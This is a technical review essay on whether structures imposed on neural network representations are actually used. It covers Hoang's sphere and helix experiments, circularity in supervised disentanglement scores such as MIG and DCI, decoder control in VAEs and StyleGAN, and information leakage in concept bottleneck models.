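Hoang introduced the new losses at the same time, so it is less clear which of them made the difference. Rewarding the later layers for responding to the shape may have been essential. But making country harder to read elsewhere could have had a similar effect alone, because the ordinary task loss would have pushed the later layers to use whatever source was left. Training with each loss separately would settle this.

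The fifth stage put more pressure on the complement and raised the causal deltas to 3.50 and 2.69. The probe on the complement now scored 0.573 for the sphere and 0.568 for the helix, down from nearly 1 at the third stage. The results table shows the sphere's complement score falling slightly in the last stage, from 0.576, although Hoang's commentary says it rose. The AUC of a linear probe on all 64 coordinates did rise, from 0.574 to 0.620. A little information therefore remained readable in the complement, and a more flexible probe might find more, so Hoang is right not to claim that the reserved coordinates contain the only copy.

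The changes also made the network worse at its tasks. Between the first and last stages, mean task AUC fell from 0.9975 to 0.9674 with the sphere and from 0.9963 to 0.9576 with the helix. Hoang describes task performance as preserved, which is fair for country, whose AUC ended at 0.9996 with the sphere and 0.9949 with the helix. Nearly all the decline was in the other seven features. Their average AUC, calculated from the same figures, fell from about 0.997 to 0.963 with the sphere and from 0.996 to 0.952 with the helix. With the sphere, the average chance of ranking a random negative example above a random positive one on these features rose from roughly 0.3 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

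### Four tests on the finished networks

Hoang then froze both networks and edited the reserved coordinates on a balanced set of texts kept out of training.

The first test, ablation, set all three coordinates to zero, which gave every text the same reserved code. Any remaining ability to rank the texts had to come from the complement. Country AUC fell to 0.532 for the sphere and 0.565 for the helix, so the later layers could evidently extract very little from the complement.

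The replacement test was the same measure as the causal delta, with the same values of 3.50 and 2.69. Hoang also compared how much the country output moved with the average for the other seven outputs. The country output moved 73 times as much with the sphere and 47 times as much with the helix, so the edit wasn't simply disrupting the whole network.

For the swap test, Hoang paired each country text with a text that mentioned no country and exchanged their reserved codes. The country output shifted in the predicted direction by 4.44 for the sphere (92 times the movement in the other outputs) and 7.19 for the helix (128 times). Hoang regards this as the best of the four tests because it uses codes that the network produced. The test is also partly independent of the training, which directly rewarded the response to ideal replacement codes.

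The path test moved a code gradually from the positive radius to the negative one, with the complement held at its average. The country output fell at every step for both shapes, by a total of 3.50 for the sphere and 5.17 for the helix.

These results are good evidence that both final networks use their reserved coordinates. For the sphere, they also suggest that the network uses the intended geometry. The sphere's path test followed a single direction outwards, while its replacement test averaged over points all around the sphere, yet the two gave almost exactly the same change. We would expect this if the later layers depend on distance from the centre and only slightly on direction.

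The helix results are less clear. The path test, which followed one position on the coil, produced nearly twice the change of the replacement test, and the swap produced an even larger change. The response probably depends on where along the coil a text lies, although holding the complement at its average may explain part of the difference. The network's own codes had also drifted from the target. Their spread along the coil was only 0.78, compared with 0.995 at the third stage, and their average error in radius had risen from 0.097 to 0.211. The network clearly uses something in those three coordinates, but saying that it computes with the helix would overstate the result.

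### Pereverzev's two discs

Pereverzev, who entered the same competition, doubted afterward that a designer can dictate a shape at all. His first network had formed two clumps without a prescribed shape. He then added a loss meant to produce two discs and kept the penalty on linear readout, but the positives merged into one cloud.

The network still recognised countries with 94.8 per cent accuracy. A nonlinear probe did as well as before, and the linear probe's AUC rose to 0.650. Pereverzev concludes that a network follows a prescribed shape only as long as the shape doesn't conflict with its main task. He suspects that no arrangement could have formed two discs and hidden country from a linear probe while still letting the network classify it correctly.

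His own first network makes this hard to believe. It classified country with 94.9 per cent accuracy, its linear AUC was close to chance, and its positives lay in two separate clumps. That arrangement is much closer to two neat discs than a single cloud is, though it isn't an exact match.

The shape loss itself is a more likely culprit. Pereverzev compares the discs to two magnets that pull equally hard from either side, so that the points get stuck in the middle. Suppose the centres of the discs are at d and −d on a line, and the loss pulls a text at position x towards both of them. The loss is then

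(x − d)² + (x + d)² = 2x² + 2d²

which is lowest at x = 0, exactly halfway between the discs. If his loss worked like this, it was asking for a single cloud. A matching loss of the kind Hoang used doesn't have this problem. It must pair half the texts with each disc, so a cloud in the middle costs about d² per text, while two clumps at the centres cost nothing.

Hoang's sphere also counts against the general claim. In the final network, the two classes lay close to their prescribed radii and covered the sphere evenly, a linear probe on the whole layer scored only 0.62, and country AUC was 0.9996. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS* reports a similar result from an attempt to put its ring in the layer's shared coordinates instead of in the change between layers. The ring formed, and its radius predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93,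 so hiding the feature was harder than forming the shape.

Pereverzev's conclusion holds in a weaker form. He admits that a heavier weight on the shape loss might have produced the discs while reducing accuracy or concealment, and Hoang's networks did do worse, though mostly on the other seven features. The helix lost some of its form once the other pressures were added, and the version with three turns didn't work. So a designer can impose a shape, but how well it holds depends on the shape, the loss and whatever else the network has to do. Getting the network to use the shape is a further problem. At the third stage, Hoang had imposed both shapes almost perfectly, but the later layers still made almost no use of them.

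### How far the result reaches

One network that doesn't use a recoverable structure is enough to refute the claim that recovered structures must be used, but not to show how often they go unused. Hoang's networks are tiny, only country was given a prescribed shape, and each stage has a single set of results, with no measure of how much they would vary across random starts. The difference between a causal delta of 0.02 and one of 3 is probably too large to be luck, but the differences between the sphere and the helix are less certain.

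A single training run can give a misleadingly good or bad impression of how well an edit works. For each experiment in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained 60 small autoencoders from different random starts. An autoencoder squeezes an input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The inputs here were colours, and the training tied red to the first of the narrow layer's four or five coordinates. The researchers scored how closely the damage from an edit tracked a colour's similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect match. Subtracting the red component while the network processed an input scored 0.95 ± 0.02. Permanently zeroing the weights for that coordinate, in a version of the network designed for this, scored 0.86 ± 0.15, a much wider spread between runs.

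The network also used the structure they imposed. In the selected four-coordinate network, subtracting the red component raised the reconstruction error for pure red from zero to 0.284 and left the errors for lime and purple unchanged. The architecture helps explain why this result differs from Hoang's third stage. The second half of an autoencoder receives only the narrow layer's output, so very few other coordinates could carry information about red, whereas Hoang's later layers had 61 spare coordinates.

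Large language models have far more room outside an imposed structure. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a model trained to write simple flags for chosen concepts into 16 of its 3,072 coordinates. The paper concedes that this seems like it should not work, because the other 3,056 remain unconstrained. This is the same worry as with Hoang's complement.

A large model can also benefit from an imposed shape in a way the shape alone doesn't explain. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on questions such as which month comes four months after June. They trained it to place the numbers in each question on ideal circles within certain planes of its activation space, with no training signal on its answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per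 cent.

When Todd and colleagues copied the trained model's activations in the planes of the sharper circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent. Copying activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The loss had evidently changed more than the shape it targeted, and much of the improvement depended on those other changes. The trained model may still need its circles, since they could help only in combination with the other changes.

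## Supervised disentanglement: recovering factors that were supplied as labels

Hoang used labels to tie one feature to three coordinates, and then used the same labels to measure how well this worked. Researchers studying disentanglement have done much the same with whole datasets. They want a representation in which each latent factor, such as the size or colour of a drawn object, has one or more coordinates of its own. Many supply the factors as labels during training, and then report a score computed from the same list of factors.

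### Variational autoencoders

Much of this work uses variational autoencoders, or VAEs, a variant of the autoencoders in Fraser and Wielopolski's colour experiments. The first half of a VAE, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of latent coordinates, often ten. For each coordinate it outputs a mean and a variance instead of a single number. The network draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and the second half, the decoder, turns the drawn values back into an image. Training lowers this loss:

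loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over the coordinates z for an input x, and p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, usually an independent standard normal distribution for each coordinate. The KL divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE variant usually has a larger value. The KL term penalizes storing information about the input, so without labels the encoder learns to use a coordinate only if it helps the decoder enough to offset the penalty. The term also keeps the codes close to the prior, so a user can draw a random point from the prior and decode it into a new image.

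Disentanglement means that a network's latent coordinates, which are numbers it computes, match the latent factors, which are variables that someone assumes generated the data.

### Why the data alone cannot fix the coordinates

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this match from unlabelled data alone. Their proof depends on rotating the latent space. Suppose that size s and colour c are independent and that each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

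a = (s + c)/√2 and b = (c − s)/√2

A two-dimensional bell curve is round, so turning it by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. The variables a and b are therefore also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A decoder that receives a and b can compute size, s = (a − b)/√2, and colour, c = (a + b)/√2, and then draw the same images with the same probabilities. One model has separate coordinates for size and colour and the other mixes them in both coordinates, but no collection of unlabelled images can show which model is right.

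The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just those that follow a bell curve. One can transform each factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every factor, and then reverse the transformation. There are infinitely many such rotations.

An unsupervised method can still recover a dataset's factors if its architecture happens to suit the data, and some models do so by accident. But Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, and found no reliable way to produce a well-disentangled one. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no way to identify the good runs without labels.

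### Two ways for labels to enter

In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues tried two ways of using labels. They trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples.

One way adds a term to the loss:

−Σᵢ [vᵢ log σ(zᵢ) + (1 − vᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ))]

Here vᵢ is the value of factor i, scaled to between 0 and 1. The encoder's mean for coordinate i is zᵢ, and σ is a function that maps any number into that range. The term is smallest when σ(zᵢ) equals vᵢ, so each coordinate learns to match the factor with the same index. The designer has decided which coordinate will hold which factor before training starts.

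The other way leaves the loss unchanged. The researcher trains several models without labels, computes a label-based disentanglement score for each, and keeps the best. The published model has a high score partly because the researcher discarded the models with low ones, though the method can look unsupervised because no label changes a weight. In their earlier paper, Locatello and colleagues warned that tuning a method this way can substantially bias a study.

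Both ways worked with as few as 100 labels, and with that many, putting the labels into the loss did better in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. The follow-up study discloses its supervision and scores its models on separate test data, so the scores are good evidence for its claim that a few labels are enough to produce high-scoring representations. The reasoning becomes circular when someone uses the scores to argue that a model learned the factors without labels, or that its decoder uses the labelled coordinates to generate images.

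### The scores

The mutual information gap, or MIG, is one of the most widely used disentanglement scores. The mutual information I(z; v) is the average number of bits by which knowing coordinate z reduces uncertainty about factor v. It is zero if the two are independent, and it cannot exceed H(v), the entropy of the factor, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

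where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the coordinates with the most and second-most information about factor vₖ. The gap is 1 when one coordinate completely determines each factor and no other coordinate, taken alone, carries any information about it.

Separated attribute predictability (SAP) uses prediction instead of mutual information. For each factor, the researcher trains a simple predictor on each coordinate alone and subtracts the second-best result from the best. SAP is the average of these differences over the factors. Modularity measures how close each coordinate comes to carrying information about only one factor, averaged over the coordinates. Two coordinates that both copy size would reduce MIG and SAP but not modularity, while a coordinate that mixes size with colour would reduce modularity.

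All three scores compare the encoder's coordinates with a list of factors. If the designer used the same list in the loss, training has already pushed the network towards much of what the scores reward. As with Hoang's shapes, a high score is still evidence that the training worked, especially since the loss doesn't directly stop a second coordinate from copying the same factor. But it is little evidence that the decoder uses the labelled coordinates, because a high score is almost as likely if the decoder doesn't use them.

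Calculating a disentanglement score doesn't involve the decoder, so the score can't be evidence about how a model generates images. In the few-labels study, Locatello and colleagues trained some encoders on labels alone, with no decoder, and could still compute disentanglement scores for them.

### A perfect gap with an unused coordinate

A small example shows how completely the score and the decoder can come apart. Suppose the data have one factor, a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Coordinate 1 copies the factor. Coordinate 2 is a separate coin toss. Coordinate 3 is the exclusive-or of the factor and coordinate 2, which means that it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The four equally likely cases are:

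| Factor | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Coordinate 1 has 1 bit of information about the factor. Coordinates 2 and 3 have none, because each is 1 in half the cases whichever value the factor takes. The mutual information gap is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Coordinates 2 and 3 together also determine the factor, which is 1 exactly when they differ. A decoder can compute the factor from them, reconstruct every input perfectly and give coordinate 1 no weight. Changing coordinate 1 would then not affect the output, while changing coordinate 2 or 3 would flip the factor in the output. The gap stays at 1 because it is computed from each coordinate separately.

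Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, examined five scores and concluded that only MIG reliably gives low values to representations that spread a factor over several coordinates. The table is a counterexample, because coordinates 1 and 3 both change when the factor changes from 0 to 1 and coordinate 2 stays at 0, yet the MIG is perfect. The paper's argument overlooks information that coordinates carry only in combination. Sepliarskaia and colleagues did find a similar flaw in SAP, which gave 0.98 to a representation whose extra coordinate was the sum of the 25th powers of both factors.

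A trained network is unlikely to learn an exact exclusive-or, but it could easily store a factor jointly in some other way. For example, *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes a code for an electrical circuit in which the voltage is √(a² + b²). Together, a and b determine the voltage, but neither number alone predicts it.

The label loss also makes it more likely that coordinate 1 will hold information the decoder doesn't use. In an ordinary VAE, the KL term would tend to empty the coordinate if the decoder didn't need it, since filling it would raise the loss without improving the reconstruction. With a label loss, filling it lowers the loss whether or not the decoder needs it. Hoang's later layers made almost no use of the reserved coordinates for a similar reason.

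### Three methods that score alike but control unequally

Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, tested whether high disentanglement scores bring control over a decoder's output. They used dMelodies, a dataset of two-bar melodies that a program composed from nine known factors: the tonic, the octave, the scale (major, harmonic minor or blues), the rhythm of each bar, and the direction in which the notes of each of the four chords run. Because every melody follows fixed rules, they could measure the factors in a generated melody directly, without training another network to recognise them.

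Pati and Lerch compared three ways of adding labels to a VAE. I-VAE attaches a linear classifier to each chosen coordinate and trains it to predict that coordinate's factor. S2-VAE uses the loss from the few-labels study. AR-VAE arranges a factor's values along its coordinate, using a loss that depends on all the melodies in a training batch. They trained each method at three strengths and from three random starts, with a β-VAE as an unsupervised baseline.

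All three supervised methods beat the baseline on MIG, SAP and modularity, and they differed little from one another. They also reconstructed melodies with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for unsupervised methods in earlier tests on the same dataset. These results alone gave little reason to prefer one of the three methods.

To measure control, Pati and Lerch encoded 1,024 test melodies. They moved each encoding to six positions along the coordinate for one factor, decoded the results and counted which factors had changed. Ideally, moving along the rhythm coordinate would change only the rhythm. I-VAE and S2-VAE came much closer to this than AR-VAE. None of the methods controlled the scale well, and moving along the coordinates for other factors often changed it.

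Pati and Lerch's plots of the latent space help explain the difference. When they plotted the encoder's output for real melodies, the values of each factor separated cleanly along its coordinate for all three methods. When they chose points in the latent space and decoded them, large areas, which they call holes, produced melodies with no valid value for the factor, such as melodies whose notes fitted none of the three scales. Their latent density ratio is the proportion of 10,000 sampled points that decode to a valid value, averaged over the factors.

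| Method | Latent density ratio | What the decoder did |
|---|---|---|
| I-VAE | 0.448 | Moving along one rhythm coordinate gave only 5 of the 28 rhythms, in a different order from the encoder's |
| S2-VAE | 0.544 | Rhythm changed gradually, but scale also changed along a coordinate not assigned to it |
| AR-VAE | 0.244 | Scale did not change at all along its own coordinate |

Even the best method produced an invalid value almost half the time. The AR-VAE scale coordinate is closest to the exclusive-or example, because the encoder arranged the three scales neatly along it, but moving along it did not change the scale of the decoded melody.

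Pati and Lerch conclude that the label losses train a strong encoder but can leave a weak decoder. That seems right, though the latent density ratio supports it only indirectly, because the ratio measures how often the output is valid. A decoder that ignored every labelled coordinate and always produced the same valid melody would have a ratio of 1. A researcher has to move the coordinates to find out whether they control the output. Scale may also be an unusually hard case, because one wrong note can take a melody out of its scale, and S2-VAE and AR-VAE both treat the three scales as evenly spaced numbers.

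The study is still strong evidence against inferring control from a disentanglement score. The three methods had similar scores, but one gave much worse control than the other two.

### Encoders and generators in StyleGAN

A year earlier, Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, had found an even larger gap in a different kind of model. StyleGAN is an image generator that trains against a second network, which is trained to tell the generator's images from real ones. Nie and colleagues gave the generator a code listing the desired factors, and trained an encoder to read the code back from an image. One of their datasets, Isaac3D, shows a robot arm in a kitchen and has nine factors, including the colour of the object the arm holds and the height of the camera. They labelled only 0.1 per cent of its images.

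They scored the encoder and generator separately. For the encoder, they used the mutual information gap (MIG). For the generator, they supplied random codes, used another network trained on all the labels to estimate the factors in the resulting images, and computed a similar gap between the requested and estimated factors. The full method scored 0.812 on the encoder and 0.965 on the generator.

They then removed the term that penalised the generator when the encoder could not recover the requested code. The encoder's score fell only to 0.719, but the generator's fell to 0.130. On Falcor3D, a dataset of living-room scenes, the same change left the encoder's score at 0.680 and reduced the generator's from 0.754 to 0.034. The encoder could still recover the factors from an image, but the generator's images barely reflected the factors requested.

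Nie and colleagues also report a trade-off between the two abilities. When they gave the code-recovery term more weight in the encoder's training, the encoder's score on Isaac3D rose from 0.812 to 0.880 and the generator's fell from 0.965 to 0.888. But the new scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, and on Falcor3D both scores fell. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the two abilities can differ within a model than that improving one usually harms the other.

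The separation is also less surprising here than in a VAE, because StyleGAN's generator never receives the encoder's output, so nothing forces the two to be consistent. Pati and Lerch found that even in a VAE, where the decoder receives the labelled coordinates directly, good control was not ensured.

### The same scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on the scores that both studies questioned several years ago. *GDLAM* (2026), which describes a model that learns codes for robot actions, reports MIG, modularity and the related score DCI against seven factors: six dimensions of the robot hand's motion and the state of its gripper. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) uses known generative factors to guide a model's latent space, and proposes a new score that is high when each factor correlates with only one coordinate. If a designer guides a model with a set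 of factors and then scores it on the same set, the new score is circular in the same way as the old ones.

Joshi and colleagues give the most thorough recent criticism of these scores. They wrote their encoders by hand instead of training them, so they knew exactly how each code related to the factors, and any error came from the score itself. One common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a different coordinate and averages the correlations. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as examples. A code that mixed all the factors together scored as high as 0.97 when the factors were strongly correlated.

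DCI had a different fault. It trains a predictor for each factor and measures whether each coordinate matters for only one factor. Its score for a code that mixed the factors rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting a random encoder's score next to that of the encoder being evaluated.

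Their results show that a high score may be wrong even about the encoder. The results don't cover control, because none of the hand-written encoders had a decoder. A better test for control already existed in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024), which changes one part of the latent code, decodes the result and uses a classifier to check which factors changed in the image. An unused coordinate would fail this test, since changing it would not affect the image.

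### The defence that labels identify the factors

Supporters of supervised disentanglement can reasonably defend supplying labels, because the problem has no unique answer without some extra information. The impossibility theorem shows that unlabelled data can't distinguish separate coordinates for size and colour from rotated mixtures of the two. Labels make the factors identifiable, which means that any model that fits the data perfectly must recover the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as their order or scale.

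Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, proved a version of this that goes well beyond copying labels into coordinates. They assume that d independent factors Z generate each input, and that each label is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise:

Y = ΓZ + noise

The network computes a representation Φ(X) and predicts the labels as ΘΦ(X), where Θ is a matrix. Suppose there are as many labels as factors, Γ and Θ are invertible, the input preserves all information about the factors, and the factors are not normally distributed. If the network predicts as well as possible while keeping the components of Φ(X) independent, then Φ(X) equals the true factors apart from order and scale.

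The best prediction of the labels is ΓZ, so ΘΦ(X) = ΓZ and Φ(X) = Θ⁻¹ΓZ. The representation must therefore be a linear mixture of the true factors. A classical theorem shows that a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors has independent components only if each component contains a single factor. Requiring the factors to be non-Gaussian rules out the rotation that made unsupervised learning impossible.

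Each label in this setting may mix all the factors, so recovering the factors takes more than reproducing the labels. The designer supplies the mixtures and the requirement of independence, and the separate factors follow from them. An experiment that finds those factors gives real support to the assumptions. The matrix Θ also has to use the representation, because it has no other information about the input. A VAE that ties coordinate 1 to the size label has neither advantage, because the loss specifies the factor directly and the decoder can get size from other coordinates.

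The defence answers the objection that the model has learned arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't show that the decoder uses the factors the encoder has found.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what labels guarantee about a generator. They divide disentanglement into two properties, which are easiest to see with a coordinate for size:

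- **Consistency:** as long as the size coordinate stays fixed, the generated object keeps the same size, whatever happens to the other coordinates.
- **Restrictiveness:** changing only the size coordinate changes nothing except the size.

A coordinate disentangles size if holding it fixed keeps size fixed (consistency) and changing it alone changes only size (restrictiveness). Shu and colleagues proved that labelling only size guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness, even if the generator reproduces the joint distribution of images and labels perfectly. For example, suppose size and colour are independent coin tosses, as are the generator's two coordinates. The generator sets size equal to coordinate 1 and colour equal to the exclusive-or of coordinates 1 and 2. All four combinations of size and colour appear equally often, as they do in the data, and coordinate 1 always agrees with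 the size label. But changing coordinate 1 alone changes both size and colour.

Labelling every factor guarantees both properties, provided that the generator matches the data. Each factor then depends only on its own coordinate, so changing the size coordinate can't affect colour or any other factor.

Pati and Lerch labelled all nine factors, but between about 46 and 76 per cent of the values in their decoded samples were invalid. The guarantee applies only to generators that match the data, and theirs were far from doing so.

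Labels on one factor often work better than the theory guarantees. Across 864 models, each trained for only one of the two properties on a single factor, Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated. They attribute this to the tendencies of the networks and call it a likely source of confusion, since it makes labels on a single factor look sufficient. Their measurements also use an encoder, which they trained afterwards to invert the generator. This is more informative than scoring an encoder trained on the labels, because the inverse depends on what the generator does, but the measurements are only as reliable as the inversion.

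### Checks that can fail

**Decoder traversals.** The most direct check is to change one coordinate, decode the result and measure every factor in the output. The researcher should name the coordinate and the expected change beforehand, and measure the output without using the model's own encoder. The fixed rules of dMelodies are ideal for this. A classifier trained on labelled images can also work, even though it uses the same factor list as the loss, because its readings would still not change if the decoder ignored the coordinate.

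A traversal has to test both of Shu and colleagues' properties, restrictiveness and consistency. In the exclusive-or example, the unused coordinate 1 is perfectly restrictive because changing it doesn't affect the output. It fails on consistency because the output changes when coordinates 2 and 3 vary independently. But if the researcher takes coordinates 2 and 3 only from real inputs with the same value of coordinate 1, their exclusive-or always equals coordinate 1, so the output never changes and coordinate 1 passes both tests. The researcher therefore has to vary coordinates 2 and 3 independently, even though the resulting combinations may fall in one of the holes that Pati and Lerch found.

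Traversals can also reveal a coordinate that controls more than the factor it is named for, a problem related to leakage.

To show that a model has discovered the structure of its data, a researcher must leave some of that structure out of the labels. The researcher can label some factors, train the model, and then check whether it has learned separate coordinates for the others. The labels for the withheld factors must also not be used to choose the model.

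The few-labels study came close to this by labelling only two factors in some runs and scoring the models on all of them. With 100 examples, training on the two labelled factors did better than using their labels only to select a model in half the comparisons, down from 70.5 per cent when all the factors were labelled. This suggests that much of the benefit of the label loss went to the labelled factors. But it isn't a clean test, because the models with partial labels also had less information overall, and the score averaged labelled and unlabelled factors.

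Withholding only one factor makes the test too easy. If a model has one coordinate per factor and labels fix all but one coordinate, the last coordinate can change only the remaining factor. If the researcher withholds two or more factors, the model can again mix them by rotation, so a separate coordinate for each would be stronger evidence. The impossibility theorem means that such a success must come from the architecture or the data, and the researcher should try to explain which.

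A decoder may have learned each combination of factors separately. To test this, a researcher could remove every blues melody with a particular rhythm from the training data, while keeping other blues melodies and other melodies with that rhythm. After training, she would set the scale coordinate to blues and the rhythm coordinate to that rhythm. If the decoder produced the correct melody, this would be good evidence that it uses the two coordinates separately, because it could not have memorised the combination. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a decoder can use both coordinates and still generalise badly.

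Nie and colleagues ran a similar test with images. They trained a modified StyleGAN on scenes in which the robot arm always stood in the middle, then gave it scenes with the arm on the right, holding an object whose shape was absent from the training data. Changing fine details such as colour left the new position and shape intact. However, the generator received a shrunken copy of the scene as input, so it didn't have to construct the new position from a code, and Nie and colleagues judged the results by eye.

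Supporters often argue that disentangled representations should let a second network learn from fewer examples. In their unsupervised study, Locatello and colleagues tested this by comparing a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with more efficient learning. The test of efficiency was fair, but the classifier predicted the same factors that the scores used, so good accuracy would partly measure the same thing as the score. A better test would use a task whose answers played no part in training or selecting the representation.

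## Information outside the imposed variables and extra information inside them

A disentanglement score can correctly show that a coordinate contains its labelled factor and still miss two faults. The first is redundancy, where the complement also contains the feature, so the imposed structure is only one of several routes to the output. The second is leakage, where the coordinate carries information beyond the concept it is named for, so the name misdescribes what later layers use from it.

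At the third stage, Hoang's networks had a redundant copy of the country information, and a probe could read country from the complement about as well as from the sphere. No probe on the sphere could have revealed this copy, because its only input is the sphere's three coordinates. Concept accuracy does not detect leakage because it compares a rounded yes or no with the label, and rounding discards any other information in the exact value.

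### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Such a model first predicts a list of labelled concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Given a knee X-ray, it might predict whether there are bone spurs and other signs of arthritis, then use these predictions to grade the arthritis. A doctor can see which concepts led to the grade, correct a wrong one and get a new grade.

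The model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concepts and f turns the concepts into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training it. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, using the loss

task loss + λ × concept loss

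In a bottleneck model, the input can affect the answer only through the concept outputs, so the answer can't draw on a second copy of a concept stored outside them. But a model with accurate concepts need not base its answer on those concepts, because the outputs are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than whether each concept is present.

### An extra bit in a correct answer

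Suppose a bottleneck model has to decide whether a restaurant review is favourable, and its only concept is "mentions food". Half the reviews that mention food are favourable, as are half of those that don't, so the concept is useless for the task. The model scores the concept at 0.9 for favourable reviews that mention food, 0.7 for unfavourable reviews that mention it, and 0.1 for reviews that don't.

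All these concept predictions are correct when rounded to yes or no, and their AUC is 1. But f can classify every food review correctly by checking whether the output is above 0.8. The one extra bit that f uses is the choice between 0.9 and 0.7, since a "yes" alone contains no information about whether the review is favourable.

Joint training rewards this code. The concept loss for a true "yes" is minus the natural logarithm of the output, which is 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.357 at 0.7. Compared with giving 0.9 to every food review, the code adds 0.126 to the average concept loss on those reviews, but it can cut their task loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to almost nothing. Raising λ may do little to prevent such codes, because one that uses 0.99 and 0.98 adds only 0.005 compared with a constant 0.99.

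If a user corrects the concept by setting "mentions food" to 1 for every review that mentions food, the value no longer encodes whether the review is favourable. As a result, f treats all of these reviews as favourable, and its accuracy on them falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

### The experiments of 2021

A bottleneck model with a single concept should predict the answer about as well as the concept's true value does, and no better. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models on one concept at a time, using 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts. The table gives the root mean square error in the predicted arthritis grade.

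| What the prediction uses | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

Predicting the grade from the joint model's value for the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 from the concept's true value. The model's value was supposed to represent a single medical sign, but it did almost as well as all ten of the model's values together, so it must have carried a good deal of information about the grade itself.

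The results of Margeloiu and colleagues already gave some sign that sequential models leak too. Their sequential model beat the true concept value for nine of the ten concepts, by at most 0.09, and tied on the tenth. They blamed joint training for leakage, and thought that nothing in sequential training would encourage it because g is trained without the task labels.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models leak. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained g on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's two outputs. f reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

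Training had not rewarded g for encoding parity. Parity leaked because a concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it acts as a rough coordinate for the image. The "is 4" output correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, which alone predicts parity with 86 per cent accuracy.

Meaningless concepts also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of images with random planes and used which side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the true concept labels predicted the digit's parity with 78.3 per cent accuracy, and the model's probabilities for those concepts predicted it with 92.4 per cent accuracy. Only the difference of 14.1 percentage points is leakage, because the true labels already contained some information about the digit.

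A third experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The answer was yes when at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were yes. Any two of the concepts determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ it depends on the third, so predictions from two concepts alone can reach an AUC of 0.875 at best. A joint model with only two of the concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two outputs also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent in the data.

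Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unlabelled coordinate, hoping it would learn the missing concept. They concluded that it did not do so consistently, because its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. This conclusion may be too pessimistic. A spread that wide means that many runs had AUCs near 0 or 1. Because no label fixed the coordinate's direction, it may often have learned the concept with its sign reversed, which would give an AUC near 0. The two labelled outputs still leaked information about the missing concept, predicting it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

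### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to pass f only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model that passed probabilities to f was still highly accurate. Rounding them to yes or no lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

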